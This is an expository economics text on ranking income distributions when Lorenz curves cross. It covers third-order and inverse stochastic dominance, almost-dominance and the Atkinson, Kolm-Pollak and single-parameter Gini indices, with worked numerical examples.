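A small Gini discount can produce this reversal. With the square root as u and a discount of 1 − 0.08G, lottery 1 is worth 7.582 and lottery 2 is worth 7.573, so the person prefers 1. Lottery 3 is worth 4.931 and lottery 4 is worth 4.936, so she prefers 4. The added chance of getting nothing makes both lotteries in the second pair very unequal, which reduces the relative advantage of the safer one. Without the discount, she would choose 2 and 4.

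The discount allows this reversal but excludes the opposite one, a prediction that can be tested. Experiments with a wider range of probabilities and prizes have produced results that are hard to reconcile with existing theories. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) studied this pattern together with a related one, in which people's choices change when the experimenter replaces an outcome that both lotteries share. They found regularities that no prominent alternative to expected utility could explain, and proposed a new model based on "upside potential".

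## Ranking distributions whose curves cross

When two generalised Lorenz curves cross, as they do for A = (1, 6, 8, 13) and C = (3, 4, 7, 14), inequality-averse people can disagree about which distribution is better. Any criterion that ranks such a pair therefore requires an assumption about preferences beyond a dislike of inequality, and that assumption rules out the preferences of some of the people who disagree.

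Lorenz curves often cross. In 1973 Atkinson compared 66 pairs of countries, using data that Simon Kuznets had collected. The curves ranked 24 per cent of the pairs, crossed once in 71 per cent and crossed more than once in 5 per cent.

### Giving more weight to transfers among the poor

In 1976 Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed the principle of diminishing transfers. Under this principle, a progressive transfer between two people whose incomes differ by a given amount does more good the poorer they are. In A, one unit could go from the person with 6 to the person with 1, or from the person with 13 to the person with 8, and the gap is 5 in both cases. If u is the square root, the transfer between the poorer pair adds 0.20 to total utility and the transfer between the richer pair adds 0.03.

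The gain from a small transfer is the difference between the slopes of u at the two incomes. This gain never grows when both incomes rise by the same amount if the slope falls at a diminishing rate, which for a smooth u means the third derivative u‴ is never negative. The square root and the logarithm meet this condition, as does the utility function of any risk-averse person who would never pay more to avoid a given gamble as she became richer. The function that is flat above an income of 8 does not, because its slope drops abruptly from 1 to 0 at that point.

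One lottery third-order stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high an expected utility for every u with u′ ≥ 0, u″ ≤ 0 and u‴ ≥ 0. To test for this, let T(z) be the average squared shortfall below a target z, that is, the average of max(z − X, 0)². If no outcome exceeds M, Taylor's theorem gives

average of u = u(M) − u′(M)(M − μ) + ½u″(M)T(M) − ½∫₀ᴹ u‴(z)T(z) dz.

A distribution therefore dominates another if its mean is at least as high and its squared shortfall is no larger for any target z. Both conditions are also necessary, because the ranking must hold for every utility function in the class, and u(x) = x and u(x) = −max(z − x, 0)² are either in the class or limits of functions in it.

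The squared shortfalls, added up over the four people, are as follows:

| Target | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 25 | 53 | 218 | 270 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 16 | 40 | 196 | 248 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 13 | 42 | 217 | 270 |

C's squared shortfall is never higher than A's, at these targets or between them, so C dominates A. C and B = (2, 6, 8, 12) remain unranked, because C's squared shortfall is smaller than B's for low targets but larger for high ones.

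A and C have the same mean and the same variance, so the first three terms of the formula are equal for both. Only the sign of u‴ then matters:

- The logarithm has a positive third derivative and prefers C, with an average of 1.77 against 1.61.
- The quadratic 40x − x² has a third derivative of zero and gives both distributions an average of 212.5.
- The function 1000x − x³ has a negative third derivative and prefers A, with an average of 6,268.5 against 6,205.5.

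All three functions are increasing and concave over the incomes in these lists. A person with the last function approves of every progressive transfer, but she thinks moving a unit from someone with 13 to someone with 8 does three times as much good as moving one from someone with 6 to someone with 1. Anyone who finds that priority perverse has a reason to accept the third-order criterion.

Anthony Shorrocks and James Foster derived the criterion from transfers in 1987. Their basic step combines a progressive transfer with a regressive one higher up the income scale, in amounts that leave the variance unchanged. The change from A to C is such a step, because the progressive transfer of 2 units lowers the sum of squared incomes by 12 and the regressive transfer of 1 unit raises it by 12. In the theory of risk, the reverse change, from C to A, is an increase in downside risk.

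### When comparing variances is enough

Suppose two distributions have the same mean and their Lorenz curves cross once. The distribution whose curve is higher at the bottom third-order dominates the other exactly when its variance is no larger. As the target rises, the other distribution's average squared shortfall minus its own first grows from zero, then shrinks, and ends at the difference between the variances. If this gap is not negative at the end, it is not negative at any target. C has a higher curve than B at the bottom but a larger variance (18.5 against 13), so neither third-order dominates the other.

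*Welfare rankings of income distributions* (1988) uses the variance to rank distributions whose generalised Lorenz curves cross once, and argues that this can justify choosing equity over efficiency when the two conflict. Justifying that choice requires excluding the preferences of people who care only about the mean. Third-order dominance as defined above includes those preferences, so it never ranks the distribution with the lower mean higher. Like generalised Lorenz dominance, it leaves C and D = (2, 7, 7, 16) unranked.

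James Davies and Michael Hoy extended the variance test in 1995 to curves that cross several times. At each crossing, the poorest people up to that rank have the same combined income in both distributions, so we can compare the variances within these groups. The distribution whose curve starts higher dominates if its variance is no larger than the other's in each of these groups and in the whole population.

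Davies and Hoy also presented their condition as necessary, but Chiu showed in 2007 that it is not. For example, the curves for (2, 9, 16, 16, 17) and (1, 13, 13, 13, 20) cross twice. The second crossing comes after the third person, where the combined income so far is 27 in both lists. The variance among these first three people is 32.7 in the first list and 32 in the second, so the test fails. Yet the first list has the smaller total squared shortfall at every target above 1. For targets between 13 and 16, the totals are closest at 14.5, where they are 186.5 and 189. The variance for the first list counts the full distance between the third person's income of 16 and the average of 9, although 16 is above the 14.5 target. The variance for the second list leaves out the fourth person, whose income of 13 is below the target.

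### Measuring distance by rank

The principle of diminishing transfers compares pairs of people with the same income gap. In 1976 Farhad Mehran proposed instead comparing pairs with the same proportion of the population between donor and recipient. *Mean-Spread-Preserving Transformations* (Aaberge, 2003) explains that this version suits rankings that weight incomes by rank. Such a ranking satisfies Mehran's principle when its weights fall in steps that get smaller towards the top, that is, when g‴ ≥ 0 for a smooth weighting function g.

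Scarsini and Muliere (1989), in *A note on stochastic dominance and inequality measures*, used a matching test, third-degree inverse stochastic dominance, to rank distributions whose Lorenz curves intersect. It accumulates the area under the generalised Lorenz curve from the bottom, and requires the dominating distribution to have at least as much area up to every rank. Measured in units of 1/32, the areas are:

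| | Up to 1/4 | Up to 1/2 | Up to 3/4 | Up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 31 | 74 |
| B | 2 | 12 | 36 | 80 |
| C | 3 | 13 | 34 | 76 |

C is ahead of A throughout, so this test also ranks C above A. The formula in the previous section gives the same answer, because C's lead over A was 2(w₁ − w₂) − (w₃ − w₄), which cannot be negative if the steps between weights get smaller towards the top. C is ahead of B in the poorer half but behind it by the end, so the test does not rank B and C.

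*A Theory for Ranking Distribution Functions* (Aaberge, Havnes and Mogstad, 2014) interprets these areas without using third derivatives. The area up to rank p equals p²/2 times the Gini welfare of the poorest fraction p, which is their mean income times one minus the Gini coefficient among them. The poorer half of A is (1, 6) and the poorer half of C is (3, 4). Both have a mean of 3.5, but incomes are more equal in C's poorer half, so its Gini welfare is 3.25, compared with 2.25 in A's. One distribution dominates another if the Gini welfare of its poorest fraction p is at least as high for every p.

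The Gini coefficient has the same role here as the variance has for utilities. Zoli (1999), in *Intersecting generalized Lorenz curves and the Gini index*, showed that the Gini coefficient determines the ranking when the generalised curves cross once, and extended the result to several crossings. One distribution dominates the other if its curve is higher at the bottom and its overall Gini welfare is at least as high.

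Zoli (2002), in *Inverse stochastic dominance, inequality measurement and Gini index*, also identified the transfers behind the criterion. They are ordinary progressive transfers and combinations of transfers that favour poorer people but leave the Gini coefficient unchanged. A becomes C in two steps. A combination of the second kind changes A to (2, 5, 7, 14), and then a progressive transfer moves one unit from the second-poorest person to the poorest.

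### Starting from the top

Someone can accept the principle of transfers and still think that the large gaps are at the top and that narrowing them matters more than narrowing gaps at the bottom. Aaberge therefore introduced a second test, which accumulates the area under the curve from the top down. He calls the two criteria upward and downward dominance, after the direction in which the area accumulates. Downward dominance corresponds to rank weights that fall in increasingly large steps towards the top. The Gini weights fall in equal steps, so they are on the boundary between these weights and those for upward dominance.

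The downward test reverses the pattern among the three lists. It compares the areas from each rank up to the top. Starting at ranks 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, the areas are 80, 78, 68 and 44 for B; 76, 73, 63 and 42 for C; and 74, 73, 65 and 43 for A. B dominates C because each of its areas is larger. A and C are now the unranked pair, because C has the larger area from 0 but A has the larger areas from 1/2 and 3/4.

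When two generalised Lorenz curves cross once, the distribution with more Gini welfare ranks higher on the upward test if its curve is higher at the bottom, and on the downward test if its curve is higher at the top. An analyst who can choose the test after seeing the data can therefore nearly always obtain a ranking, but it will be the same as the ranking by Gini welfare.

Lando and Bertoli-Barsotti show in *Weak orderings for intersecting Lorenz curves* that neither test can rank two distributions with equal Gini coefficients if their Lorenz curves cross an even number of times. An example is (2, 6, 12, 14) against (1, 9, 9, 15). The first list's curve is higher at both ends and lower in the middle. If we add up the first curve's height minus the second's, starting from either end, the running total is positive at first but must turn negative before the other end, because the total areas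 under the curves are equal. For such cases, they propose an ordering that accumulates the difference between the income share of the richest fraction t and that of the poorest fraction t. It ranks the first list higher, since the richest and poorest people's incomes are closer together there.

Accumulating the areas again gives fourth-degree criteria, and so on. Each degree ranks every pair the previous one ranks, and possibly more. Scarsini and Muliere showed that the single-parameter Ginis, whose exponents control how much weight goes to the lowest incomes, agree with the successive degrees of upward dominance. At a high enough degree, the upward criterion ranks any two different finite lists, because almost all the weight goes to the lowest rank at which they differ.

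C overtakes B at the fifth degree, where the corresponding single-parameter Gini gives the poorest of four people 68 per cent of the weight. B stays ahead at every degree of the downward sequence. Raising the degree can therefore put either distribution ahead, depending on which sequence is used.

The two sequences also have different limits. Aaberge and colleagues show that upward dominance ends in Rawls's maximin rule, which depends only on the lowest income, and downward dominance in a comparison of means. The weights in the downward sequence become more nearly equal as the degree rises. In the family of welfare functions they use for this sequence, at the third degree the person at the fifth percentile counts 1.9 times as much as the median person, but at the sixth only 1.07 times as much. So as downward dominance focuses more on inequality at the top, it gradually becomes indifferent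 to inequality. When the means are equal, the distribution with the lower maximum income ranks higher in the limit.

### Where the utility and rank tests part

Comparing shortfalls and comparing generalised Lorenz curves give the same ranking at second order. The rankings can differ at third order, where the tests compare accumulated areas, because a smaller accumulated shortfall does not imply a larger accumulated area under the generalised Lorenz curve.

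The move from A to C transfers income within two pairs of neighbours. In A, both pairs have the same gap in rank and in income, so both versions of the transfer principle apply. Adding 10 to the richest person's income in each list gives (1, 6, 8, 23) and (3, 4, 7, 24). The second list is still better by the rank test, because nobody's rank has changed and the extra 10 cancels out. The utility test no longer ranks the two lists, because the regressive transfer now takes place across an income gap of 15, which makes the variance larger in the second list.

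The two approaches can contradict each other. Compare (2, 9, 9, 14) with (1, 10, 11, 12), which have the same mean and curves that cross once. The poorest person is better off in the first, which also has the smaller variance (18.25 against 19.25), so everyone with a non-negative u‴ finds it at least as good. The second has more Gini welfare (6.375 against 6.25), so it dominates by the downward rank test. The upward rank test ranks neither above the other. Anyone using a third-order criterion must therefore decide whether to measure the distance between two people by the difference in their incomes or by the number of people ranked between them.

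For an individual facing a lottery, the income version has the more familiar justification, because it follows from assuming that people become no more averse to a given gamble as they grow richer. The rank version is easier to defend for someone who cares about relative position. Its drawback is that the value of a transfer is the same whether the people involved have similar incomes or very different ones.

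### How much the finer criteria add in practice

Aaberge and colleagues applied the rank tests to United Kingdom household incomes, adjusted for inflation and household size, in 14 of the years from 1994 to 2010. They sampled households with a man aged 25 to 64. Generalised Lorenz dominance ranked 45 of the 91 pairs of years. Third-degree upward dominance ranked few or no additional pairs, and only upward dominance of a quite high degree ranked substantially more. Third-degree downward dominance ranked all but one pair.

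The ranking it produced shows welfare rising until 2007, then falling after the financial crisis to about its 2000 level. In 2007 the equally distributed equivalent under the Gini welfare function was above €24,000 per person, and the loss due to inequality was about €11,400.

Downward dominance may have done so well because average incomes changed a lot over the period. A year with a higher mean will usually have more Gini welfare too. If its curve is lower only near the bottom, the downward test can rank it above the other year, but the upward test cannot. The upward test also depends heavily on the lowest incomes in the survey, which are the most likely to be wrong. The result therefore does not show that concern for the top is generally the more powerful assumption. Shorrocks and Foster had found that transfer sensitivity, which favours the bottom, ranked significantly more pairs in their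 data.

The second application shows how much the choice of test can matter. Connecticut's Jobs First experiment randomly assigned 2,396 welfare recipients to a new programme and 4,803 to the existing one. The new programme let people earn up to the federal poverty line without losing benefits, but stopped their benefits after 21 months. The two groups' curves crossed for income, including benefits, over the following four years.

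Jobs First ranked higher under third-degree downward dominance, and its advantage was 10.9 per cent under the Gini welfare function. Upward dominance gave no ranking until the ninth degree, where it favoured the old programme. The old programme was 14.4 per cent ahead under the corresponding welfare function, which gives a person at the fifth percentile 89 times the weight of the median person. Someone who cares more about gaps at the bottom has no reason to accept the downward test, and if she also rejects such extreme weights, she cannot rank the two programmes at any moderate degree.

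### Allowing small violations

All the criteria so far require an advantage at every target or rank, so a tiny violation can prevent a ranking. For example, generalised Lorenz dominance does not rank a certain payment of 2 against a lottery that pays 1 with 1 per cent probability and 1,000 otherwise, because the lottery has the lower worst outcome. Yet a person would choose the certain payment only if going from 1 to 2 were worth more than 99 times as much to her as going from 2 to 1,000.

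Moshe Leshno and Haim Levy introduced almost stochastic dominance in 2002 to exclude people like this. One distribution almost dominates another if the violation makes up no more than a share ε of the total area between the two curves, where ε is below one half. *Distorted stochastic dominance* (Lando and Bertoli-Barsotti, 2019) describes later work on this idea, including Tzeng and colleagues' 2013 adjustment to its main theorem and Tsetlin and colleagues' 2015 extension to higher orders.

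For B and C, which have equal means, the curves to compare are those of the expected shortfall S(z). B's lead in expected utility is

∫ (−u″(z)) · (S_C(z) − S_B(z)) dz.

The area where B has the smaller shortfall, summed over the four people, is 13, and the area where C has the smaller shortfall is 2. The violation, ε, is therefore 2/15 of the total, or about 13 per cent. The quantity −u″ measures how quickly the slope of u falls. B still ranks above C if the highest value of −u″ is no more than 6.5 times the lowest, even if −u″ is highest wherever C has the smaller shortfall and lowest wherever B does. In general, the highest value can be up to 1/ε − 1 times the lowest.

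This condition can exclude ordinary preferences as well as eccentric ones. For the logarithm, −u″ is 49 times as large at 2 as at 14, and a person with logarithmic utility prefers C to B. An analyst who sets ε at 15 per cent ranks B above C and treats her preferences as extreme, while one who sets it at 10 per cent finds no ranking. The theory does not specify which value to use. The meaning of a given ε also depends on the range of outcomes. Between 100 and 112, −u″ for the logarithm varies by a factor of only about 1.25, so a value of ε that excludes the logarithm for small incomes would admit it there.

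Almost-dominance also cannot reproduce the ranking of C over A, even though everyone whose utility function has a non-negative third derivative agrees on it. The area where C has the smaller shortfall and the area where A does are both 6, because the two lists have the same variance. The violation is therefore exactly one half, and no permitted value of ε ranks the pair. Researchers have nevertheless applied the method in other fields. *Making socioeconomic health inequality comparisons when health concentration curves intersect* uses a rule of this kind for curves that show how health is distributed across socioeconomic ranks.

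Lando and Bertoli-Barsotti adjust the criterion gradually through the ranks, replacing each cumulative probability p with pᵏ and then applying second-order dominance. If k is a whole number, this compares the best of k independent draws from each lottery. As k grows, the criterion approaches first-order dominance. Values below 1 put more weight on low outcomes and rank more pairs than the generalised Lorenz curve does. C dominates A when k is about 0.76 or lower, and dominates B when k is about 0.45 or lower. The largest k that gives a ranking measures how strong the dominance is, but someone still has to decide how small a k is acceptable.

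In *Minimum Inequality Aversion and Welfare Ranking of Income Distributions*, Zheng excludes people at the other extreme, who hardly mind inequality and whose inclusion prevents generalised Lorenz dominance from ever favouring a distribution with a lower mean. Zheng sets a minimum inequality aversion by choosing a benchmark utility function, then compares the generalised Lorenz curves of the benchmark utilities instead of the incomes. With the logarithm as the benchmark, (5, 5) ranks above (2, 9) despite its lower mean, because its lowest utility and its total utility are both higher.

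With the square root as the benchmark, C beats A, so everyone at least as inequality-averse as that utility function implies prefers C, whatever the sign of their own utility function's third derivative. With −1/x as the benchmark, C also beats B, whereas almost-dominance with ε at 15 per cent ranked B above C. Almost-dominance limits how sharply u may bend, which excludes people who care overwhelmingly about the poorest, while a benchmark sets a minimum level of inequality aversion, which excludes people who care too little about them.

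## Choosing an index that ranks every pair

Even the third-order tests did not rank B = (2, 6, 8, 12) and C = (3, 4, 7, 14). An agency that publishes a yearly inequality figure, or a government choosing between two tax schedules, needs a ranking without such gaps. An index provides one, but whoever uses it accepts every preference its formula implies, including those about pairs on which inequality-averse people disagree.

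### From welfare to an index

The equally distributed equivalent of a distribution, written ξ, is the income which, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. If welfare is the average of u,

ξ(x) = u⁻¹((1/n) Σᵢ u(xᵢ)).

For a lottery, ξ is the certain payment that is as good as the gamble. The gap between ξ and the mean measures how much income a society could give up, without any loss of welfare, if it shared the rest equally. We can express the gap as a share of income, 1 − ξ/μ, or as an amount, μ − ξ. With the square root as u, the results are as follows:

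| | Mean | ξ | 1 − ξ/μ | μ − ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6.11 | 0.128 | 0.89 |
| B | 7 | 6.45 | 0.079 | 0.55 |
| C | 7 | 6.40 | 0.086 | 0.60 |
| D | 8 | 7.16 | 0.105 | 0.84 |

D = (2, 7, 7, 16) is more unequal than B by either measure, but it has a higher ξ because its larger total outweighs the extra inequality.

An index value such as 0.079 means little on its own. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, suggests translating it into the division of a cake with the same index value. For two people and the square root, B's index of 0.079 corresponds to a split of 77 to 23, and an index of 0.25 corresponds to about 93 to 7.

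### What should leave inequality unchanged

Suppose average income in B doubles to 14. Doubling every income gives (4, 12, 16, 24), and adding 7 units to every income gives (9, 13, 15, 19). On the relative view of inequality, doubling every income leaves inequality unchanged, while adding 7 units to each reduces it. On the absolute view, adding 7 units leaves inequality unchanged, while doubling increases it.

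The relative view is more common among economists. Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed the absolute view in 1976. Moyes (2009), in *Mesurer les inégalités économiques*, traces the proposal to an observation about growth. Doubling every income in B gives (4, 12, 16, 24), and adding 7 units to each gives (9, 13, 15, 19). Progressive transfers lead from the first distribution to the second, so anyone who accepts the principle of transfers and regards equal additions as neutral must conclude that doubling every income increases inequality. Kolm agreed with that conclusion. When B doubles, the richest person gains 12 units and the poorest gains 2, so the gap between them grows from 10 to 20. Kolm called relative measures "rightist" and absolute ones "leftist".

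The absolute view also implies that a recession that halves every income makes society more equal, even though the poorest person's income in B falls from 2 to 1. Supporters of the view may find this awkward.

Each view has its own Lorenz criterion. The ordinary Lorenz curve serves the relative view. For the absolute view, Moyes (1987), in *A new concept of Lorenz domination*, introduced a criterion that compares absolute Lorenz curves:

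AL(p) = ∫₀ᵖ (Q(t) − μ) dt = GL(p) − pμ.

This curve starts at zero, dips below it and returns to zero. Its depth at p is the amount, per member of the whole population, that would raise the average income of the poorest fraction p to the general mean. At p = 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, the heights are −1.25, −1.5 and −1.25 for B; −1, −1.75 and −1.75 for C; and −1.5, −1.75 and −2 for D. C's curve is never below D's and is sometimes above it, so C is less unequal than D on the absolute view, although their ordinary Lorenz curves cross.

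The ordinary Lorenz curve of x is nowhere below that of y exactly when every relative inequality index that satisfies symmetry, population copying and the principle of transfers is no higher for x than for y. The same holds for absolute indices and absolute Lorenz curves. Both results follow from the theorem for equal means. We scale y in the relative case, or shift it in the absolute case, until its mean equals that of x. By assumption this does not affect inequality, so the theorem applies.

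Moyes compares household incomes in seven countries, after taxes and transfers and adjusted for family size. The relative and absolute criteria each rank 18 of the 21 pairs, but they order some pairs differently. Norway is less unequal than Germany and Sweden by the relative criterion but more unequal than both by the absolute one.

Ebert (1997), in *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare*, considers every view on which the neutral changes form a one-parameter family of linear transformations. He finds only two kinds besides the relative and absolute views. The first is intermediate between those two, and treats a change as neutral if income plus some fixed positive amount changes by the same proportion for everyone. The second, which he calls "ultra-rightist", allows the rich to gain proportionally more without increasing inequality, so that (2,000, 4,000) and (3,000, 7,000) could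 be equally unequal. He expects few people to accept this second view.

### How the choice determines the utility function

For an additive ranking, the answer to the question about neutral changes leaves only one parameter open. Suppose the relative index 1 − ξ/μ stays the same when we multiply every income by λ. Then ξ must also grow by the factor λ:

ξ(λx) = λξ(x).

Let h be the function that turns u(x) into u(λx). Applying u to both sides gives

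average of h(u(xᵢ)) = h(average of u(xᵢ)).

Only a straight line has this property for all lists, so for each λ there are numbers a(λ) and b(λ) with

u(λx) = a(λ)u(x) + b(λ).

If u has a derivative, differentiating with respect to x gives λu′(λx) = a(λ)u′(x). We can choose the scale of u so that u′(1) = 1. Setting x = 1 then shows that a(λ) = λu′(λ), and therefore

u′(λx) = u′(λ)u′(x).

The only monotone solutions are powers, u′(x) = x^(−ε), and concavity requires ε ≥ 0. Integrating gives

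u(x) = x^(1−ε)/(1 − ε), or ln x if ε = 1.

Ebert obtains the same result without assuming a derivative. The corresponding indices are the Atkinson family:

ξ(x) = ((1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)), or the geometric mean if ε = 1

Atkinson index = 1 − ξ/μ.

For the absolute index, adding t to every income must raise ξ by t. The same argument gives u′(x + t) = u′(x)u′(t), once we set u′(0) = 1. The solutions are now exponentials, u′(x) = e^(−αx) with α ≥ 0, so u is −e^(−αx), up to scale, or a straight line if α = 0. This is the Kolm-Pollak family:

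ξ(x) = −(1/α) ln((1/n) Σᵢ e^(−αxᵢ))

Kolm-Pollak index = μ − ξ = (1/α) ln((1/n) Σᵢ e^(α(μ − xᵢ))).

In both families, a parameter of zero means indifference to inequality. As the parameter grows, ξ approaches the lowest income. Every member with a positive parameter ranks C above A = (1, 6, 8, 13), which agrees with the third-order criterion based on utilities.

The families treat very low incomes differently. If ε is 1 or more, a single person with no income reduces ξ to zero and raises the Atkinson index to its maximum of 1, whatever everyone else has. One wrongly recorded zero in a survey can therefore determine the result. The Kolm-Pollak index avoids this, but its parameter depends on the unit of account. An analyst who switches from euros to cents must divide α by 100 to keep the same ranking, whereas ε needs no adjustment.

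### The single-parameter Ginis

A ranking that weights incomes by rank is compatible with both the relative and absolute views. Its ξ doubles when every income doubles and rises by 7 when everyone receives 7 more units. The same weights therefore yield both a relative index, 1 − ξ/μ, and an absolute one, μ − ξ. Ebert shows that such rankings are compatible with all the linear views. An additive ranking can satisfy both the relative and the absolute requirement only if u is a straight line.

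Many choices of weights are still possible. Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *A single-parameter generalization of the Gini indices of inequality*, reduced the choice to one number, δ. Yitzhaki (1983), in *On an Extension of the Gini Inequality Index*, notes that Nanak Kakwani had reached the same index by extending Amartya Sen's measure of poverty.

One way to arrive at the family is to number people from the richest down and give each position a fixed weight, whatever the size of the population. Let S(k) be the combined weight of the k richest people. Among n people, they have a share S(k)/S(n) of the total weight. If we replace each person with m identical people, the same group becomes the richest mk of mn, and its share should not change:

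S(mk)/S(mn) = S(k)/S(n).

With S(1) = 1, setting k = 1 gives S(mn) = S(m)S(n). The only increasing solutions are powers, S(n) = n^δ, so the kth poorest of n people has the weight

wₖ = ((n − k + 1)^δ − (n − k)^δ)/n^δ.

The weights never rise towards the top if δ is at least 1. A value of 1 gives the mean, and a value of 2 gives the ordinary Gini weights. For δ above 1, the relative index is a weighted area between the diagonal and the Lorenz curve:

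G_δ = δ(δ − 1) ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^(δ−2) (p − L(p)) dp.

When δ is a whole number, ξ is the expected lowest income among δ people drawn at random with replacement. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank book, describes the ordinary Gini coefficient as the percentage by which the expected lower of two incomes falls short of the mean. For B, the expected lower of two incomes is 5, and the expected lowest of three is 4.

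Axioms about Lorenz curves can single out the value δ = 2, but the population argument alone does not.

### B against C

All three families can rank B and C either way:

| Family | Parameter | ξ for B | ξ for C | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson | ε = 0.8 | 6.080 | 6.065 | B |
| Atkinson | ε = 0.9 | 5.954 | 5.959 | C |
| Kolm-Pollak | α = 0.3 | 5.233 | 5.182 | B |
| Kolm-Pollak | α = 0.4 | 4.789 | 4.882 | C |
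| Single-parameter Gini | δ = 3 | 4.000 | 3.906 | B |
| Single-parameter Gini | δ = 4 | 3.406 | 3.531 | C |

The order changes at about ε = 0.88, α = 0.34 and δ = 3.4. Near those values the two distributions are almost equally good, so their order matters less than how close their ξ values are. At ε = 2 the difference is substantial, with ξ equal to 4.57 for B and 5.01 for C.

Rankings also reverse in real data as ε changes. In the comparison by Moyes, Norway has a lower Atkinson index than Finland at ε = 0.5 (0.041 against 0.042) but a higher one at ε = 2 (0.164 against 0.155). Canada is less unequal than the United Kingdom at ε = 2 but slightly more unequal at ε = 3.5. The ordinary Lorenz curves cross in both cases. Readers cannot see these reversals from a single published index, so an analyst should report results for several parameter values.

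### Finding a parameter with a leaky bucket

Atkinson suggested choosing ε by imagining a transfer that loses money on the way, as if someone carried it in a leaky bucket. Suppose a government takes small amounts from the richest person in B and only part of the money reaches the poorest. How many units may it take for each unit that arrives? In the Atkinson family, a small unit of income is worth 12^(−ε) to the donor and 2^(−ε) to the recipient, so the limit is

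(12/2)^ε = 6^ε.

Someone who would take up to 6 units to deliver 1 therefore has ε = 1, and she must rank C above B.

That conclusion depends on the family as well as on her answer. In the Kolm-Pollak family, the limit depends on the gap between the two incomes, which is 10 here. Solving e^(10α) = 6 gives α = 0.18, and the index with that value ranks B above C. In the single-parameter Gini family, the limit is the ratio of the two weights, 4^δ − 3^δ. Setting it equal to 6 gives δ = 1.91, and that index also ranks B above C.

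A second question, about a transfer from the person with 8 to the person with 6, can help to choose between the families. With these parameters, the limit is 1.33 units in the Atkinson family, 1.43 in the Kolm-Pollak family and 1.60 in the Gini family. Someone whose answer matches none of these needs a different index.

*Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (Fleurbaey and Zambrano, 2024) cites surveys in which the average ε was 2.9 among a group of students and 3.27 in a representative sample from Ontario. Values near 3 imply a strong preference for equality. If the donor is twice as rich as the recipient, ε = 3 justifies taking 8 units to deliver 1, a loss of 87.5 per cent.

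Whether a value of ε seems extreme depends on how the question describes it. At ε = 2, a donor twice as rich as the recipient can lose up to 4 units for each one delivered, which many people would call wasteful. The question could instead describe a larger transfer in which the donor loses the same percentage of starting income as the recipient gains. A donor with 20 then loses 2 units for each unit that reaches a recipient with 10. If the transfer continues until their incomes are equal, both have 13⅓, and 3⅓ units have disappeared. This exactly breaks even at ε = 2, because 13⅓ is the value of ξ for (10, 20). The first description sounds harsher because the limit of 4 applies only to the first tiny transfer, and the acceptable loss shrinks as the two incomes approach each other.

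### How much one person may lose for another's gain

Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose a different question: if two people start with the same income y, how much may we take from one so that the other can become richer without limit?

In the Atkinson family with ε above 1, the utility of the person who gains approaches zero from below, because u is a negative power of income. Total utility was 2u(y), so the other person's income can fall only until her utility alone equals that total:

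u(z) = 2u(y), which gives z = 2^(1/(1−ε)) · y.

The income z, her protected income, is half of y at ε = 2 and about 71 per cent of y at ε = 3. If ε is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so a large enough fortune for one person would justify taking everything from the other. Fleurbaey and Zambrano consider this hard to defend, and point out that applied studies often use values of 0.5 and 1. Within the Atkinson family, anyone who rejects the complete sacrifice must choose an ε above 1 and therefore rank C above B.

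The protection weakens when more people gain. If m others grow rich without limit, the same calculation gives (m + 1)^(1/(1−ε)) · y. At ε = 3, the protected share falls from 71 per cent with one beneficiary to 58 per cent with two and 10 per cent with 99. Someone who found 71 per cent acceptable might not accept 10 per cent, so a question about two people does not cover everything ε implies for a large population.

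The Kolm-Pollak family protects all but a fixed amount, (ln 2)/α, of a person's income. If α is 0.34, that amount is about 2 units, whether the person starts with 10 or 1,000. Someone who starts with less than that has no protection. Fleurbaey and Zambrano regard this as a serious disadvantage and suggest other utility functions that protect a larger fraction of lower incomes.

That analysis covers only additive rankings. None of the single-parameter Ginis protects any income, because the richest person's income always has a fixed positive weight. For two people, the ordinary Gini weights are 3/4 on the lower income and 1/4 on the higher, so (0, 40) is as good as (10, 10).

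### Copying the population

A formula can rank every pair and still depend on something that should not matter. Suppose each person's weight is a fixed fraction k of the weight of the next poorer person, so that the weights from the poorest up are 1, k, k² and k³. This seems a natural way to give priority to the worst-off. C's lead over B is then

1 − 2k − k² + 2k³ = (1 − 2k)(1 − k²).

C ranks higher if k is below 1/2, and B ranks higher if k is between 1/2 and 1. At k = 0.6, B scores 11.07 and C scores 10.94.

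Replacing each person with two identical people does not change the income shares, the Lorenz curves or the means. But C now leads by 9.60 to 9.21, because there are twice as many people between any two income levels. The weights therefore fall faster, as if k had been replaced with k², which is 0.36.

Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, proves that copying both lists enough times reverses the original ranking whenever it disagrees with leximin, the rule that compares the worst-off first. With enough copies, the lowest rank at which the lists differ outweighs everything above it. Wei objects to the reversal because copying changes neither the pattern of incomes nor how the totals compare. The objection is not to leximin itself, which someone might accept for other reasons. A user can avoid the problem by defining the weights through population shares, as the single-parameter Ginis do.

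Wei also examines a version that attaches the weights to distinct income levels instead of people. This version has a more basic flaw, because it can count a gain that harms nobody as a loss. With k = 0.6, four people with incomes of 9 have a total score of 36. If one person's income rises to 10, the new level receives the lower weight and the total drops to 33.

### Testing an index against the Lorenz curve

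Another check is to see whether an index agrees with Lorenz dominance on the pairs that dominance already ranks. Hippeläinen (2026), in *Measuring inequality and social stratification with Lorenz curvature*, proposes a family of indices based on how sharply the curve bends. A sharp bend indicates a sudden jump in income, which could mark a boundary between classes. The curvature at rank x is

κ(x) = L″(x)/(1 + L′(x)²)^(3/2),

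and the index is (∫₀¹ κ(x)^q dx)^(1/q), where q is at least 1 and larger values give more weight to the sharpest bends. (Hippeläinen writes p for this parameter.)

One of Hippeläinen's examples compares the Lorenz curve x³ with a curve that is nearly straight on each side of a sharp bend at the middle rank. The second curve is nowhere below the first, so every index that respects Lorenz dominance ranks it as no more unequal. The curvature index does so at q = 1, where it is about 0.95 for the first curve and 0.38 for the second. The two values are equal at about q = 1.87, and for higher q the index is larger for the second curve, even though that curve dominates the first.

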